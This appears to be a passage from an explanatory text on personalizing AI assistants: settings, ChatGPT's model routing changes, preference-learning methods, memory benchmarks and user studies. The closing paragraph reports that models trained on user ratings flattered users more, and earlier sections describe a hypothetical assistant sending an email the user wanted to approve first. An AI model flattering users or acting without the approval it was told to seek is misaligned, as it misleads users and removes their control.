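A student who wants homework answers without explanations can save that preference as a setting instead of repeating it with every question. The developer then doesn't have to guess what kind of student is asking.

### How the settings work

*Standing instructions*, such as "answer in one line", are saved text that the software adds to every conversation. They can cover anything the user can put into words, including exceptions, so Amira could ask for one-line answers unless a decision costs money. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the limit for these instructions in ChatGPT from 1,500 to 5,000 characters on paid plans, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The new limit allows about 800 words, enough for many exceptions, some of which may contradict each other.

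*Style presets* let users choose a style such as "friendly" or "professional", typically using instructions the developer has written for the model. Sliders can also rely on prewritten instructions. For *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024) built chatbots with five sliders for formality, personification (how human the chatbot sounds), empathy, sociability and humor. Each slider ran from 1 to 5, and each position had a written definition in the model's instructions.

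The definitions alone didn't always work. When a user sounded sad, the chatbot tended to sympathize even with empathy at its lowest setting, so the researchers instructed the model to draft a reply, compare it with the settings and revise it. With this extra step, users rated the match between the sliders and the replies at 3.75 out of 5.

A *length setting* can be a request for a short or long reply, or a strict limit on the number of tokens. A model can plan its answer around a request but may still write too much. It cannot exceed a strict limit, but the limit can cut the answer off in the middle of a sentence.

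*Thinking effort* is how much a model reasons before it replies. Higher effort usually makes the model write more intermediate steps, which can improve the answer but lengthens the wait. If high effort adds 50 seconds and lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 10 percent to 5 percent, the wait is worthwhile on average only when a wrong answer would waste more than 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) of the user's time. A wrong answer could easily waste that much time on a tax return, but rarely on a trivia question.

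A *layered answer* shows a summary first and the rest on request. The user needn't wait again for the details if the model writes them in the background while the user reads the summary. At 25 tokens a second, a model writes 240 words of detail in about 13 seconds, and a user takes 15 seconds to read a 60-word summary.

| Setting | What it is meant to change | What it may change by accident |
|---|---|---|
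| Standing instructions | Detail, pace or control, as the user describes | Replies in situations the user didn't have in mind |
| Style preset | Mostly tone | Detail, because a warmer reply may be wordier |
| Length | Detail | Pace, and whether a reply includes reasons or warnings |
| Thinking effort | Quality of the result | Pace, because the user waits longer |
| Layered answers | Detail | Pace, and whether the user sees a point in the hidden part |

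Participants in the slider study linked tone to answer length. One complained that high sociability buried useful information in "unnecessarily wordy answers", and another associated too much empathy with long-winded replies. Someone who keeps asking for shorter answers may need a less chatty preset.

None of these settings guarantees that Carla will see an email before it goes out. For that she needs a permission mode.

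### ChatGPT's move to automatic routing and back

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a model that reasoned at length had to pick one from a menu. With GPT-5, released on August 7, OpenAI introduced what it called "a single auto-switching system", in which software called a *router* selected a model for each message based on whether the message needed reasoning. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the selection depended on the type and complexity of the request, the tools required, and explicit wording such as "think hard". Paid users could still select GPT-5 Thinking, but they lost access to older models such as GPT-4o.

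Many people objected. Some were used to GPT-4o's tone and were upset that it disappeared without warning, as MacRumors reported in *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). Others complained about simple mistakes. These complaints are weak evidence against routing itself, because many were about tone and, according to 9to5Mac (2025), the router was down for much of launch day.

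Within a week, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paid users and added a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", predicting that "most users will want Auto". It then made GPT-5's default personality warmer, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised a personality that was warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o" (quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*), which implies that a single default tone would still annoy some people.

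The choices then changed repeatedly. The table follows them for subscribers to Plus, which cost $20 a month at the GPT-5 launch.

| Date | How Plus users could choose the amount of thinking | Automatic switching |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 or GPT-5 Thinking | Built into GPT-5 |
| August 12, 2025 | Auto, Fast or Thinking | In Auto |
| September 17, 2025 | Standard or Extended time within Thinking | In Auto |
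| March 17, 2026 | Instant or Thinking, with further effort settings | Optional, under "Configure" |
| June 10, 2026 | Instant, Medium or High | Optional, in settings |
| August 6, 2026 | A slider for how much thought goes into a reply | Optional, in settings |
| September 14, 2026 | The options in the model picker | Retired, except for safety purposes |

Free users lost automatic switching earlier, in December 2025. OpenAI said it wanted to "maximize choice". People could still select Thinking from a menu, but anyone who never opened the menu got a fast answer to every question. Reasoning costs more to run, so the change probably saved the company money.

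Tone and format settings developed separately. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with four new personalities, one of which, Robot, gave direct answers "without extra words". In November 2025, it offered eight presets, including Efficient and Candid, and said it was experimenting with controls for how concise, warm or easy to scan replies were. On December 19, it added settings for more or less warmth and enthusiasm, and for more or fewer emojis, headers and lists. These didn't include a separate control for conciseness, so users who wanted shorter answers still had to use a preset or write an instruction.

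OpenAI sometimes changed or removed settings that users had already chosen. On January 10, 2026, it reduced the thinking time for the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also reduced Extended by mistake and didn't restore it until February 4, so people who had chosen more thinking got less of it under the same label. In March, OpenAI removed the Nerdy preset and moved its users to the default.

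Other AI companies have offered similar settings. In 2024, Anthropic gave Claude presets such as Concise and Explanatory, and let users create a style from a sample of their own writing. In 2025, Google let developers cap the number of tokens a Gemini model uses for reasoning. A cap of 1,000 tokens has a fixed meaning, unlike "Extended", whose meaning changed, but few people would know how many tokens their question needs.

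Newer designs may reduce the tradeoff between speed and reasoning effort. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it is still reasoning or using tools, and add findings later. High effort therefore need not delay the start of the answer. Users still have to wait for the complete answer, though, and might act on the first part before the model adds something important.

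### How many people change a default

The GPT-5 launch also produced rare figures on how many people used the old menu. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Altman said the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users and from 7 percent to 24 percent among Plus users.

Before the launch, about 93 percent of Plus users didn't use a reasoning model on a typical day, although they were paying for access. After the launch, the router could send their questions to a reasoning model automatically, so the increase doesn't show that people had started choosing differently. The low earlier figures also don't prove that people ignored the menu, since some may have preferred quick answers, used reasoning once a week, or saved it because their plan limited its use.

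People use some settings more than others. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over 70 percent of people who had connected health data to ChatGPT let it use the data without asking each time. The company cited this when it made new connections follow each user's general permission setting by default. That setting allows low-risk actions unless the user changes it. People connecting medical records probably think harder about permissions than about a menu of model names.

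Users who leave a default alone may still be dissatisfied with it. Most of the screen reader users who tested AskEase, for example, had never asked their usual assistant for the non-visual instructions they needed. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people some AI-generated interfaces, such as a budget planner, and asked what they would change. The participants made 332 requests. Several said they wouldn't normally have asked, because the design looked finished or they feared the AI would rebuild the whole page. Some of these wishes may have arisen only because the researchers asked, but participants had clearly kept others to themselves because asking seemed risky or tiresome.

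### Where people set the sliders

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had 327 employees of a large technology company adjust the five sliders for each of seven uses, including coding, customer service and workplace wellbeing. Participants had to try each chatbot for at least two minutes and spent an average of 4.4 minutes on each, or about half an hour in total. Most people would spend far less time on a settings page.

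Users set formality highest for customer service (2.89 out of 5) and coding (2.79), and lowest for a gaming assistant (2.10). Age and gender made no significant difference to how users set any of the five traits. Job made no significant difference to formality, but people in technical jobs chose lower settings for the other four traits than people in business jobs.

Preferred empathy levels varied much more by use than by job. The average was 3.41 for wellbeing and 2.14 for coding, a difference of 1.27, while the two job groups differed by 0.22. Someone with these average preferences who had to choose one level for everything might pick 3, and would then get nearly a full level too much empathy when coding.

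Participants disagreed with one another in ways these averages don't show. Twelve objected to empathy from a chatbot in any setting. One explained, "I know it's not genuine". The chatbots also couldn't solve real problems, so participants chose a conversational style without needing an answer. People might care less about style when they are trying to get a refund.

Users also sometimes move a slider to correct the system rather than to express a preference. In *VeriPlan* (2025), people used an AI planner with sliders for how strictly it should follow each of their rules. They rated the planner as significantly less useful without the sliders. But six participants used them to correct the model, making a rule stricter when the model overlooked it and relaxing the rules it already followed. A developer who treated those settings as priorities would conclude that people cared most about the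 rules the model was worst at following. Four participants also found the effect of the sliders unclear.

Kim and colleagues studied what a slider should describe. Their software generates interfaces and asks users about design decisions, for instance by offering alternatives or leaving a slot empty. After three people had used it for several days, the researchers showed each of them a profile of how they liked to be asked, with six sliders for qualities such as how often and how insistently. All three preferred these sliders to a checklist of individual techniques. One called choosing techniques "extra effort", whereas a slider let him say something about himself, such as that he wanted to be more inquisitive.

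All three also wanted a single profile they could adjust for particular tasks. This seems to conflict with the slider study, where the best setting depended heavily on the use. But how someone likes to answer questions may vary less between tasks than how much sympathy they want. The evidence for a lasting personal profile is also weak. In an earlier test with 12 people, Kim and colleagues found that differences between people accounted for 43 percent of the variation in how welcome the questions felt, and differences between tasks for 4 percent. With three sessions per person, chance alone would produce about 31 percent for people and 6 percent for tasks.

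### What an experiment with menus found

Researchers compared user-controlled and automatic settings long before chatbots. In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) had 27 students select items from three versions of a menu, each with up to four items at the top for quick access. In the static version, the researchers put the most useful items there in advance. In the adaptive version, software kept changing the top items based on what the student had used often or recently. In the adaptable version, the top was empty until the student added items by clicking arrows.

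Students made 200 selections with each menu. They could then rearrange the adaptable menu before repeating the same selections. The times below are from the second round.

| Menu | Average time, all 27 students | Average time, the 22 who customized properly | Students who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 seconds | 302 seconds | 4 |
| Adaptable | 319 seconds | 301 seconds | 15 |
| Adaptive | 332 seconds | 327 seconds | 8 |

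Students who arranged their own menu did as well as they did with a menu designed using advance knowledge of their task. They were slower with the adaptive menu, which changed automatically, and six students complained that it was inconsistent. More students preferred the menu they could arrange themselves to the adaptive one, but the difference could be due to chance.

Of the other five students, three didn't customize at all and two seemed not to understand how. Based on the averages, these five took about 398 seconds with the adaptable menu and 327 with the static one. So a setting that starts out empty can leave people who don't adjust it much worse off than a good default would.

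Whether customizing was worth the effort also depended on the alternative menu. Students spent an average of 142 seconds customizing. In the first round, before anyone had customized, the 22 were 78 seconds slower with the adaptable menu than with the static one. If arranging the menu saves that much each round, students would make up the time in under two rounds, or about seven weeks of the real office work the task was based on. Compared with the adaptive menu, they saved only 26 seconds a round, so making up the time would take about five months.

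Four of the five students who didn't customize properly had used the adaptable menu first, before they could see how much a well-arranged menu helped. Findlater and McGrenere suggest showing people examples. A follow-up in the thesis *Comparing static, adaptable, and adaptive menus* (2004) found no significant effect of earlier experience on willingness to customize, but the study was too small to rule out an effect.

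The speed results may not apply to chat assistants. An adaptive menu slows people down by moving the item they are reaching for, but changing the length of a reply doesn't move anything whose position users have learned. The effort of customizing is more relevant, and for a chat assistant it can be very small. If Amira spends two minutes writing an instruction that saves her 20 seconds per reply, she recovers the time after six replies. For frequent users, the main obstacle is therefore more likely to be not knowing what to change, or not knowing that they can change it, than the effort of making the change.

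### The case for and against settings

Users can read and correct their settings. Someone who asked for reasons with every answer and gets tired of them can delete that instruction. They don't need to work out what the assistant has inferred from months of their behavior, and the developer doesn't need to collect data on that behavior. A setting can still reveal something personal, but the user decides how much. For example, a blind user can ask for keyboard instructions without mentioning a disability.

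Being able to correct a setting helps only if the user realizes it caused the problem. Someone who asked for brief answers in March may blame the model when an answer in September lacks detail. Since May 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to see a list of the memories, past chats and custom instructions that helped shape a reply, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. The unannounced cut to Extended thinking is harder to defend, because users could not have found the cause in their own settings.

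Settings also depend on users knowing what they want. People misjudged what drove their choices when they ranked reasons for wanting help with email, and they may be no better at choosing a preset. Trying settings on a real question should help, since users can compare replies instead of labels, but the reply they like may not be the one that helps them more.

A setting usually stays in place, so one chosen for one task can be wrong for the next. When OpenAI introduced the thinking-time control in September 2025, ChatGPT kept each choice until the user changed it, so someone who picked Extended for a hard question would also wait longer for an easy one the next day. Since June 2026, paid users of the phone apps have been able to hold down the send button and choose a model for one message without changing their default. Amira could use this to get a carefully reasoned answer about her mortgage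 and still have her next meeting moved in seconds.

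## Systems that infer preferences and adapt

Amira has to remember to hold down the send button to get a carefully reasoned answer about her mortgage. An adaptive assistant could infer that she wants more thought put into questions about money than into questions about meetings, and adjust by itself.

### Acquiring, selecting and carrying out a preference

Li and colleagues divide this work into three stages. The assistant first *acquires* the preference by turning the user's reactions into a record of what they want. It then *selects* the right setting for the situation and finally *realizes* that setting in its replies and actions.

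Suppose Carla's assistant emails a colleague without showing her the message first, and she objects. The assistant might record only a problem with an email to the finance lead, and not her preference for seeing messages first. This is a failure of acquisition. It might record the preference but not look it up the next time she reschedules something, which is a failure of selection. Or it might find the preference, decide to ask her, and send the message anyway. Each mistake needs a different fix, but Carla can't tell which one the assistant made.

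Learning a user's preferences is hard because most reactions have several possible explanations. A correction such as "show me first" is fairly clear. But if Boris asks "Why Friday?", he may want reasons every time, or he may just be surprised by this one choice. If Amira interrupts an agent, she may want more control, or she may have noticed a typo in her request.

People's behavior can also be a poor guide to their preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four versions of a chatbot side by side. In 72 percent of cases, the version people rated highest was also the one they would pay most for. But the version they wrote to first, or most, matched their stated favorite only about 30 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random pick.

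An assistant can also misjudge a user's expertise from their wording. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people who took a software exam with an AI assistant's help. Novices' questions were about twice as long as experts' and contained more technical terms, because novices often copied the wording of the exam. A system that judged expertise from wording would have taken the novices for experts and given them short, technical replies.

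### Learning from five reactions

Suppose an assistant has to learn whether Elena wants short or detailed answers. After each answer of medium length, she asks for either a shorter version or more detail. Assume that people who want short answers ask for a shorter version 70 percent of the time, and that people who want detailed answers ask for one 30 percent of the time.

The assistant starts with no idea, so it gives each possibility a probability of 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, every request for a shorter version multiplies the odds that she wants short answers by 0.7/0.3, and every request for more detail divides them by the same number. After $k$ requests for shorter versions and $m$ for more detail, the odds are

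$$\frac{P(\text{short})}{P(\text{detailed})} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{k-m}.$$

Elena makes five requests, four at work and one at home. The table shows the probability that she wants short answers, estimated first from all her reactions together and then separately for work and home.

| Request | Place | Pooled | Work only | Home only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | work | 70% | 70% | 50% |
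| Shorter | work | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| More detail | home | 70% | 84% | 30% |
| Shorter | work | 84% | 93% | 30% |
| Shorter | work | 93% | 97% | 30% |

The pooled estimate gives a 93 percent probability that Elena prefers short answers, so the assistant will give her short answers everywhere, although her only reaction at home suggests she wants detailed ones there. More data makes this worse. If she does want short answers at work and detailed ones at home, and sends four fifths of her messages from work, the pooled odds after 50 reactions will typically be about 26,000 to 1 in favor of short answers. The assistant will therefore keep giving her short answers at home, where she wants detail.

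Keeping separate estimates for work and home avoids this mistake, but the system learns slowly because each estimate starts from nothing. A better system would treat Elena's behavior at work as weak evidence about what she wants at home. If two thirds of users want the same length in both places, her reactions at work alone imply a 66 percent chance that she wants short answers at home. Her one request for more detail at home lowers this to 45 percent. The assistant is then nearly undecided, so this is a good time to ask her. If people answer a direct question about length correctly 95 percent of the time, one question provides as much evidence as three or four reactions.

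All of these figures depend on reactions being fairly informative. If people who want short answers ask for them only 55 percent of the time, and people who want detail ask for short answers 45 percent of the time, the same five reactions support a pooled estimate of 65 percent. A system that uses 70 and 30 percent instead will be far too confident.

### Ways to use what the system has learned

A system can keep a memory file, search past conversations, or add a written description of the user to the prompt. Developers can also train the model on people's ratings.

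Kirk and colleagues compared giving a model a written description of the user with training it on users' ratings. People who had rated chatbot replies in 2023 returned two years later to try four versions of a small Llama model without knowing which was which. One was unmodified, and another was trained further on everyone's pooled ratings. A third was trained in the same way, but also received a short string of numbers before every prompt, learned from the participant's own ratings. The last had no extra training but received a written description of the participant, and for some people it used a larger Llama model.

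| Version | Chosen as the best first reply | Rating compared with the unmodified version (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled and individual training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on people in general. Learning about the individual added only about 1.5 points out of 100, and people's final rankings showed no reliable difference between the two trained versions.

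People chose replies from the model with a written description less often than those from the unmodified model, largely because the description made replies shorter. First replies averaged 262 characters with a description, 306 from the unmodified model and about 355 from the trained ones. The difference in how often people chose the described and unmodified versions was no longer significant after adjusting for length. The model was also small and dated from 2024, so a newer one might make better use of a description.

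Another method is to *condition* the reward model on a user's preferences. The model takes a profile of the user as input along with the reply, so the same one-line reply can score high for Amira and low for Boris.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models could pick which of two replies a user would prefer, given a profile of that user. A full profile contained four style preferences, such as whether replies should be concise or verbose, and about 200 statements about the user's values. The best model chose correctly about 75 percent of the time with the full profile and over 99 percent with only the relevant lines. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only examples that a strong model had answered correctly when given the relevant lines. The drop is still informative, since the full profile contained the same lines among many others.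 Without a profile, most of the models favored verbose replies.

### Training on feedback and on simulated people

In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a separate *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, for each style of help. A style description alone doesn't identify what is wrong with a particular reply. For example, "be concise" is poor guidance for fixing either a reply that buries the solution under background or one so short that it omits a step.

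In this method, the adapter writes a reply and a second model criticizes it. A copy of the original model then uses the style description and the criticism to identify more suitable words at each point in the reply. Training makes the adapter more likely to use those words, and skips replies that the second model already accepts. After training, a *router* selects one adapter or a blend of several for each request.

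In comparisons judged by a model, this system won 61.7 percent of the time against prompts describing the same styles, counting ties as half, and 59.6 percent of the time against adapters trained without criticism of particular replies. The adapters learned tone faster than depth, perhaps because changing a few words can make a reply sound warmer, while making it concise requires choosing what to leave out.

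In that test, the researchers had rewritten each request to include the preference, as in "Keep it friendly and short, please!", so the router had to recognize a preference more than infer one. A harder test used simulated students who, partway through a lesson, switched from wanting explanations to wanting questions, or the reverse, without announcing it. The router could respond only after the student's next reply, but students still had no complaint in 76.7 percent of their replies, compared with 79.2 percent for a system that knew about the switch in advance.

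Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, used simulated people to work out how an assistant that makes unprompted suggestions should treat a user it has just met. An early mistake can lead people to turn such a feature off. A language model played 1,000 people with different jobs, homes and weekly routines, and reacted to an assistant's suggestions. The researchers trained a small model on about 100,000 of these reactions, each labeled with what it concerned, such as timing or autonomy.

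The model then adapts to its real user on the user's device. If the user rejects a suggestion and says what they wanted, the software compares the model's internal activity for the rejected suggestion with its activity for the user's description. It adds part of the difference to the model's activity in later conversations, which pushes the model towards the behavior the user described. The effect grows with repeated feedback and fades when the user stops giving it.

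In simulations, performance improved when the number of training personas rose from 10 to 100, but not when it rose further to 1,000. The researchers suggest that the extra personas mostly repeated preferences the model had already seen.

### Four months with four simulated users

Li and colleagues' benchmark, MemPABench, tests whether an assistant can learn preferences over a long period. A language model plays four users, each with preferred settings for 14 attributes at work and in their personal life. Over four simulated months, each user has 99 sessions with the assistant, which handles their affairs with 83 software tools. In 94 sessions, the user reacts to the assistant's behavior without naming a setting. In the other five, something the assistant did has a bad consequence, and the user changes one preference.

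The researchers then gave the assistant new tasks covering all 28 of each user's preferences. They combined four language models with four kinds of memory. The first was a text file that a model kept condensing and the assistant read in full. The other three searched for entries similar to the user's latest message. Simple retrieval searched past messages, while the systems Mem0 and MemOS searched memories they had stored. For comparison, they ran the models with no memory, and with the correct setting written in the prompt.

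| Memory | Correct setting | Correct at work and at home, where the two differ | Correct before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple retrieval | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Text file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Correct setting in the prompt | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Choosing at random would be right 45.2 percent of the time. Retrieval therefore added almost nothing to the models' default behavior, even after four months with the same user. Averaged over the four models, the text file raised accuracy by about 20 points for one user but by less than 5 points for two others.

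Retrieval mostly failed because it brought back what earlier tasks were about, not how the user had wanted help with them. Li and colleagues checked a sample of what the models were given and found a relevant interaction preference in 7 of 334 cases with retrieval and in 60 of 111 with the text file. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant, and simple retrieval found the reminder but not the objection.

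This looks fixable, because a list of 28 settings would take up less than a page. An assistant could read the whole list every time and search only for other information. MemPABench didn't test such a list, and the assistant would still have to fill it in correctly.

Remembering more facts about a user doesn't guarantee replies that the user likes. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much simulated users liked a model's replies, including whether the length and depth of explanation suited them. DeepSeek R1 scored 28 percent higher than Qwen3, although it remembered fewer facts per user (17, compared with 43) and recalled them less accurately.

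The text file had the same weakness as the pooled estimate for Elena. Where a user wanted different settings at work and at home, the assistant used one context's setting for both in 27 percent of cases. In a personal session, one user asked the assistant to handle one task at a time. The assistant recorded this as a general rule and followed it at work, where the user wanted all topics organized in one reply. The file clearly didn't solve the problem, but its lower score for telling the contexts apart is weak evidence that it made things worse, because only 18 pairs of settings differed.

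The assistants were also worse at selecting settings for actions than for wording. With every kind of memory, they did worst on how to ask for information and handle several topics. Mistakes can do the most damage on preferences about actions, such as whether to ask before acting, and without memory the assistants did worse than chance on these.

### Models that keep explaining

When the prompt contained the correct setting, the models nearly always selected it but didn't always follow it. Five settings were especially hard to follow: terse answers, hidden reasoning, a single recommendation, and two ways of asking the user for missing information. After correctly selecting one of these, the models followed it well in only 60 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent for the other 25 settings. In one example, an assistant selected hidden reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that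 day:" with three reasons. Under the two settings for asking questions, the models mostly asked too little and guessed the rest.

For these five settings, putting the preference in the prompt raised the share of correct selections from 33 to 96 percent, but the share of well-fitting replies only from 24 to 59 percent. Better memory would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Ordinary software can help with some settings, such as by holding every outgoing email until Carla approves it, whatever the model writes. Removing unwanted reasons from the middle of a paragraph is much harder. So a user's preference for control may be hard to learn but easy to follow once learned, while a preference for brevity is harder to follow.

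*PrefIx*, the earlier benchmark by Li and colleagues, gives a rough estimate of how much successful adaptation improves a user's experience. It gave each simulated user one of 31 preference settings. Agents that took the preference into account matched it 18.5 percent better, but model judges rated the user's overall experience only 7.6 percent higher, or about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The improvement in experience ranged from 3.6 percent for Kimi K2 to 11.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The experience score also covered qualities such as coherence and keeping to a plan, which matter whatever the user's preferences.

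### How far to trust simulated users

Li and colleagues based the four users in MemPABench on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. They worked out the characters' preferences from transcripts, filled in the rest themselves, and changed the names so that models couldn't rely on prior information about the shows to answer.

Sitcom characters have strong, consistent habits, which probably makes them easier to learn about than most people. They also show how they want colleagues and friends to treat them, which may differ from what they would want from software. Four characters are too few to represent users in general.

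Kirk and colleagues tested how well simulated users can replace real ones. GPT-4o played each participant, based on that person's background and written preferences, and ranked the same four chatbots. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they reproduced the overall order of the chatbots but picked the individual participant's favorite only 32 percent of the time. This rose to 40 percent when they read the participant's real conversations. By comparison, participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69 percent of the time.

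The choice of model for simulating users also matters. Xuan and colleagues' assistant made the right decision about when to speak up 87.5 percent of the time when GPT-4.1 simulated the users, but 40.4 percent of the time when Llama 3.1 70B did.

Simulated users seem more useful for comparing methods than for predicting whether a method will suit a particular person. MemPABench is reasonable evidence that current retrieval misses interaction preferences, but its 59.2 percent figure is a poor guide to how often an assistant with a memory file would be right about a real user.

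### Tests with people

In the software exam study, 13 people had ten minutes to answer each of two sets of eight questions. They used an ordinary assistant for one set and a personalized one for the other. The personalized assistant gave novices longer answers with examples and steps, and gave experts short technical answers. It used an expertise level based on each person's job and experience, so the study tested the adaptation but not whether the assistant could infer expertise.

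Average scores on questions where people used the AI rose from 58 to 62 percent with the personalized assistant. Novices and experts improved, while people in between did slightly worse. Participants found the personalized version more mentally demanding and a little more frustrating. The study had so few participants that any of these differences could be due to chance.

Four of the novices later compared answers from the two assistants without a time limit. They found the personalized answers more helpful in 79 percent of comparisons and easier to understand in 86 percent. Correctly identifying them as novices would therefore not have been enough without also detecting whether they were in a hurry. The time limit may not fully explain the difference from the earlier results, because the personalized assistant was also slower and the later comparison included only questions where the AI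 had been helpful.

In *An LLM's Attempts to Adapt to Diverse Software Engineers' Problem-Solving Styles*, Anderson, Piorkowski and colleagues (2025) adapted explanations to the five styles that the Abi and Tim personas represent. They showed 53 engineers explanations of three short programs in COBOL, a language none of them knew. For one of the styles, each engineer saw an ordinary explanation, one written for their own end of the style's range, and one written for the opposite end.

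Explanations that matched the engineer's style helped more often than those that didn't, but the benefits were inconsistent. For one of the five styles, matching improved ratings at both ends. For two, it improved them at only one end. For the remaining two, it lowered some ratings and widened the gap between the groups. Some engineers liked the mismatched explanation as much as the matched one, or more. Each style had only about ten engineers, and the researchers counted any difference of at least 10 percent of the scale as an effect. Differences that size could easily occur by chance in such small groups.

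Xuan and colleagues also tested their assistant with 34 people, who read short scenes from daily life and picked the more appropriate of two suggestions. They preferred the personalized assistant's suggestion 62 percent of the time. The software had not adapted to these participants, and they knew nothing about the simulated people behind the suggestions, so the result suggests that the training made suggestions more sensible in general rather than better suited to each person.

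The same people then gave feedback over ten interactions. The assistant adapted to the feedback for one group, didn't adapt for another, and adapted every other time for a third. The group whose assistant always adapted gave the highest average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction. Each group had only about 11 people, so this is only weak evidence that people value adaptation. Still, several people in the third group could tell which interactions reflected their feedback, and several in the group without adaptation noticed that their ratings changed nothing.

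### Wrong guesses and unpredictable changes

Any system that infers preferences will sometimes be wrong, but some mistakes are more serious than others. After Elena's five requests, the assistant estimates a 93 percent probability that she wants short answers. If answering a question takes her 10 seconds, asking saves time on average only when a wrong guess would waste more than about 137 seconds. An answer that is too short usually wastes less time than that, so the assistant can try one without asking. Emailing a client without her approval could do much more harm, so 93 percent confidence isn't enough to skip asking.

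This suggests that an assistant could adjust detail without asking, and could start asking for approval more often after a complaint. It should get the user's agreement before asking for approval less often, especially because people tend to approve prompts without reading them. An instruction such as "always show me emails" should override anything the assistant infers from behavior.

Limiting preferences by context helps keep an assistant from applying work preferences at home, but it leaves less evidence for each context. In MemPABench, most preferences came up in only three sessions. A real assistant that divided a user's life into ten contexts instead of two might wait months for three relevant reactions. Using two or three broad contexts, and asking the user when their reactions conflict, seems more practical.

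Even correct changes can make an assistant unpredictable, as with the menus that rearranged themselves. Boris could be confused if his assistant suddenly stopped giving reasons. The assistant could announce the change once, for example by saying "I've started leaving out reasons at work" and offering a button to undo it.

### Privacy and outdated profiles

People are wary of systems that infer things about them. Participants in a study by Kirk and colleagues rated the acceptability of methods that used what they had deliberately told the system at 74 out of 100, and that of methods that relied on inference at 53. They objected most to the use of their physiological responses and psychological characteristics. They considered the use of their chat history helpful but felt that it reduced their autonomy.

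Ghate and colleagues argue that systems which profile users should get explicit permission and let people inspect or delete what they store. Users can easily do this with a written file, but it is hard with some of the more private methods. Xuan and colleagues' system can keep everything it learns on the user's phone, but stores it as numbers that users can't read. A list of settings in plain words could also stay on the phone, and would reveal much less than the conversations it was drawn from.

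A profile can also become outdated. Suppose Elena has asked for shorter answers 12 more times than for more detail at work, and then starts a new job where she wants detail. Seven in ten of her reactions now favor detail, so an assistant that counts all reactions equally needs about 30 new ones to reach an even balance. If each new reaction instead reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10 percent, the assistant typically reaches that balance after about seven. However, its estimates then remain less certain for users whose preferences never change.

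Some preferences may last long enough that forgetting them puts a system at a disadvantage. Kirk and colleagues showed people their own descriptions of good AI behavior from two years earlier, and 92 percent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and the descriptions were general. People can easily keep wanting honest answers after they stop wanting short ones.

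Given the chance, 47 percent of participants edited their old description, mostly with small changes. This supports letting users see and correct their profiles, as with the sliders over a learned profile that Kim and colleagues tested. An edit takes effect at once, whereas an assistant that learns only from reactions has to make several more mistakes before it adjusts. But people can correct a profile only if they look at it, so the assistant should show them the relevant line when their reactions start to contradict it.

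Letting users edit their profiles does little to correct a bias they enjoy, because a user who likes hearing that they are right has no reason to change the profile. Kirk and colleagues found that the versions of a model trained on people's ratings flattered users more and behaved more like a friend than the untrained model did, and that people rated replies with these traits more highly. Developers could limit what the system learns to settings such as length, pace and approval, and keep how readily it agrees with the user out of the profile.
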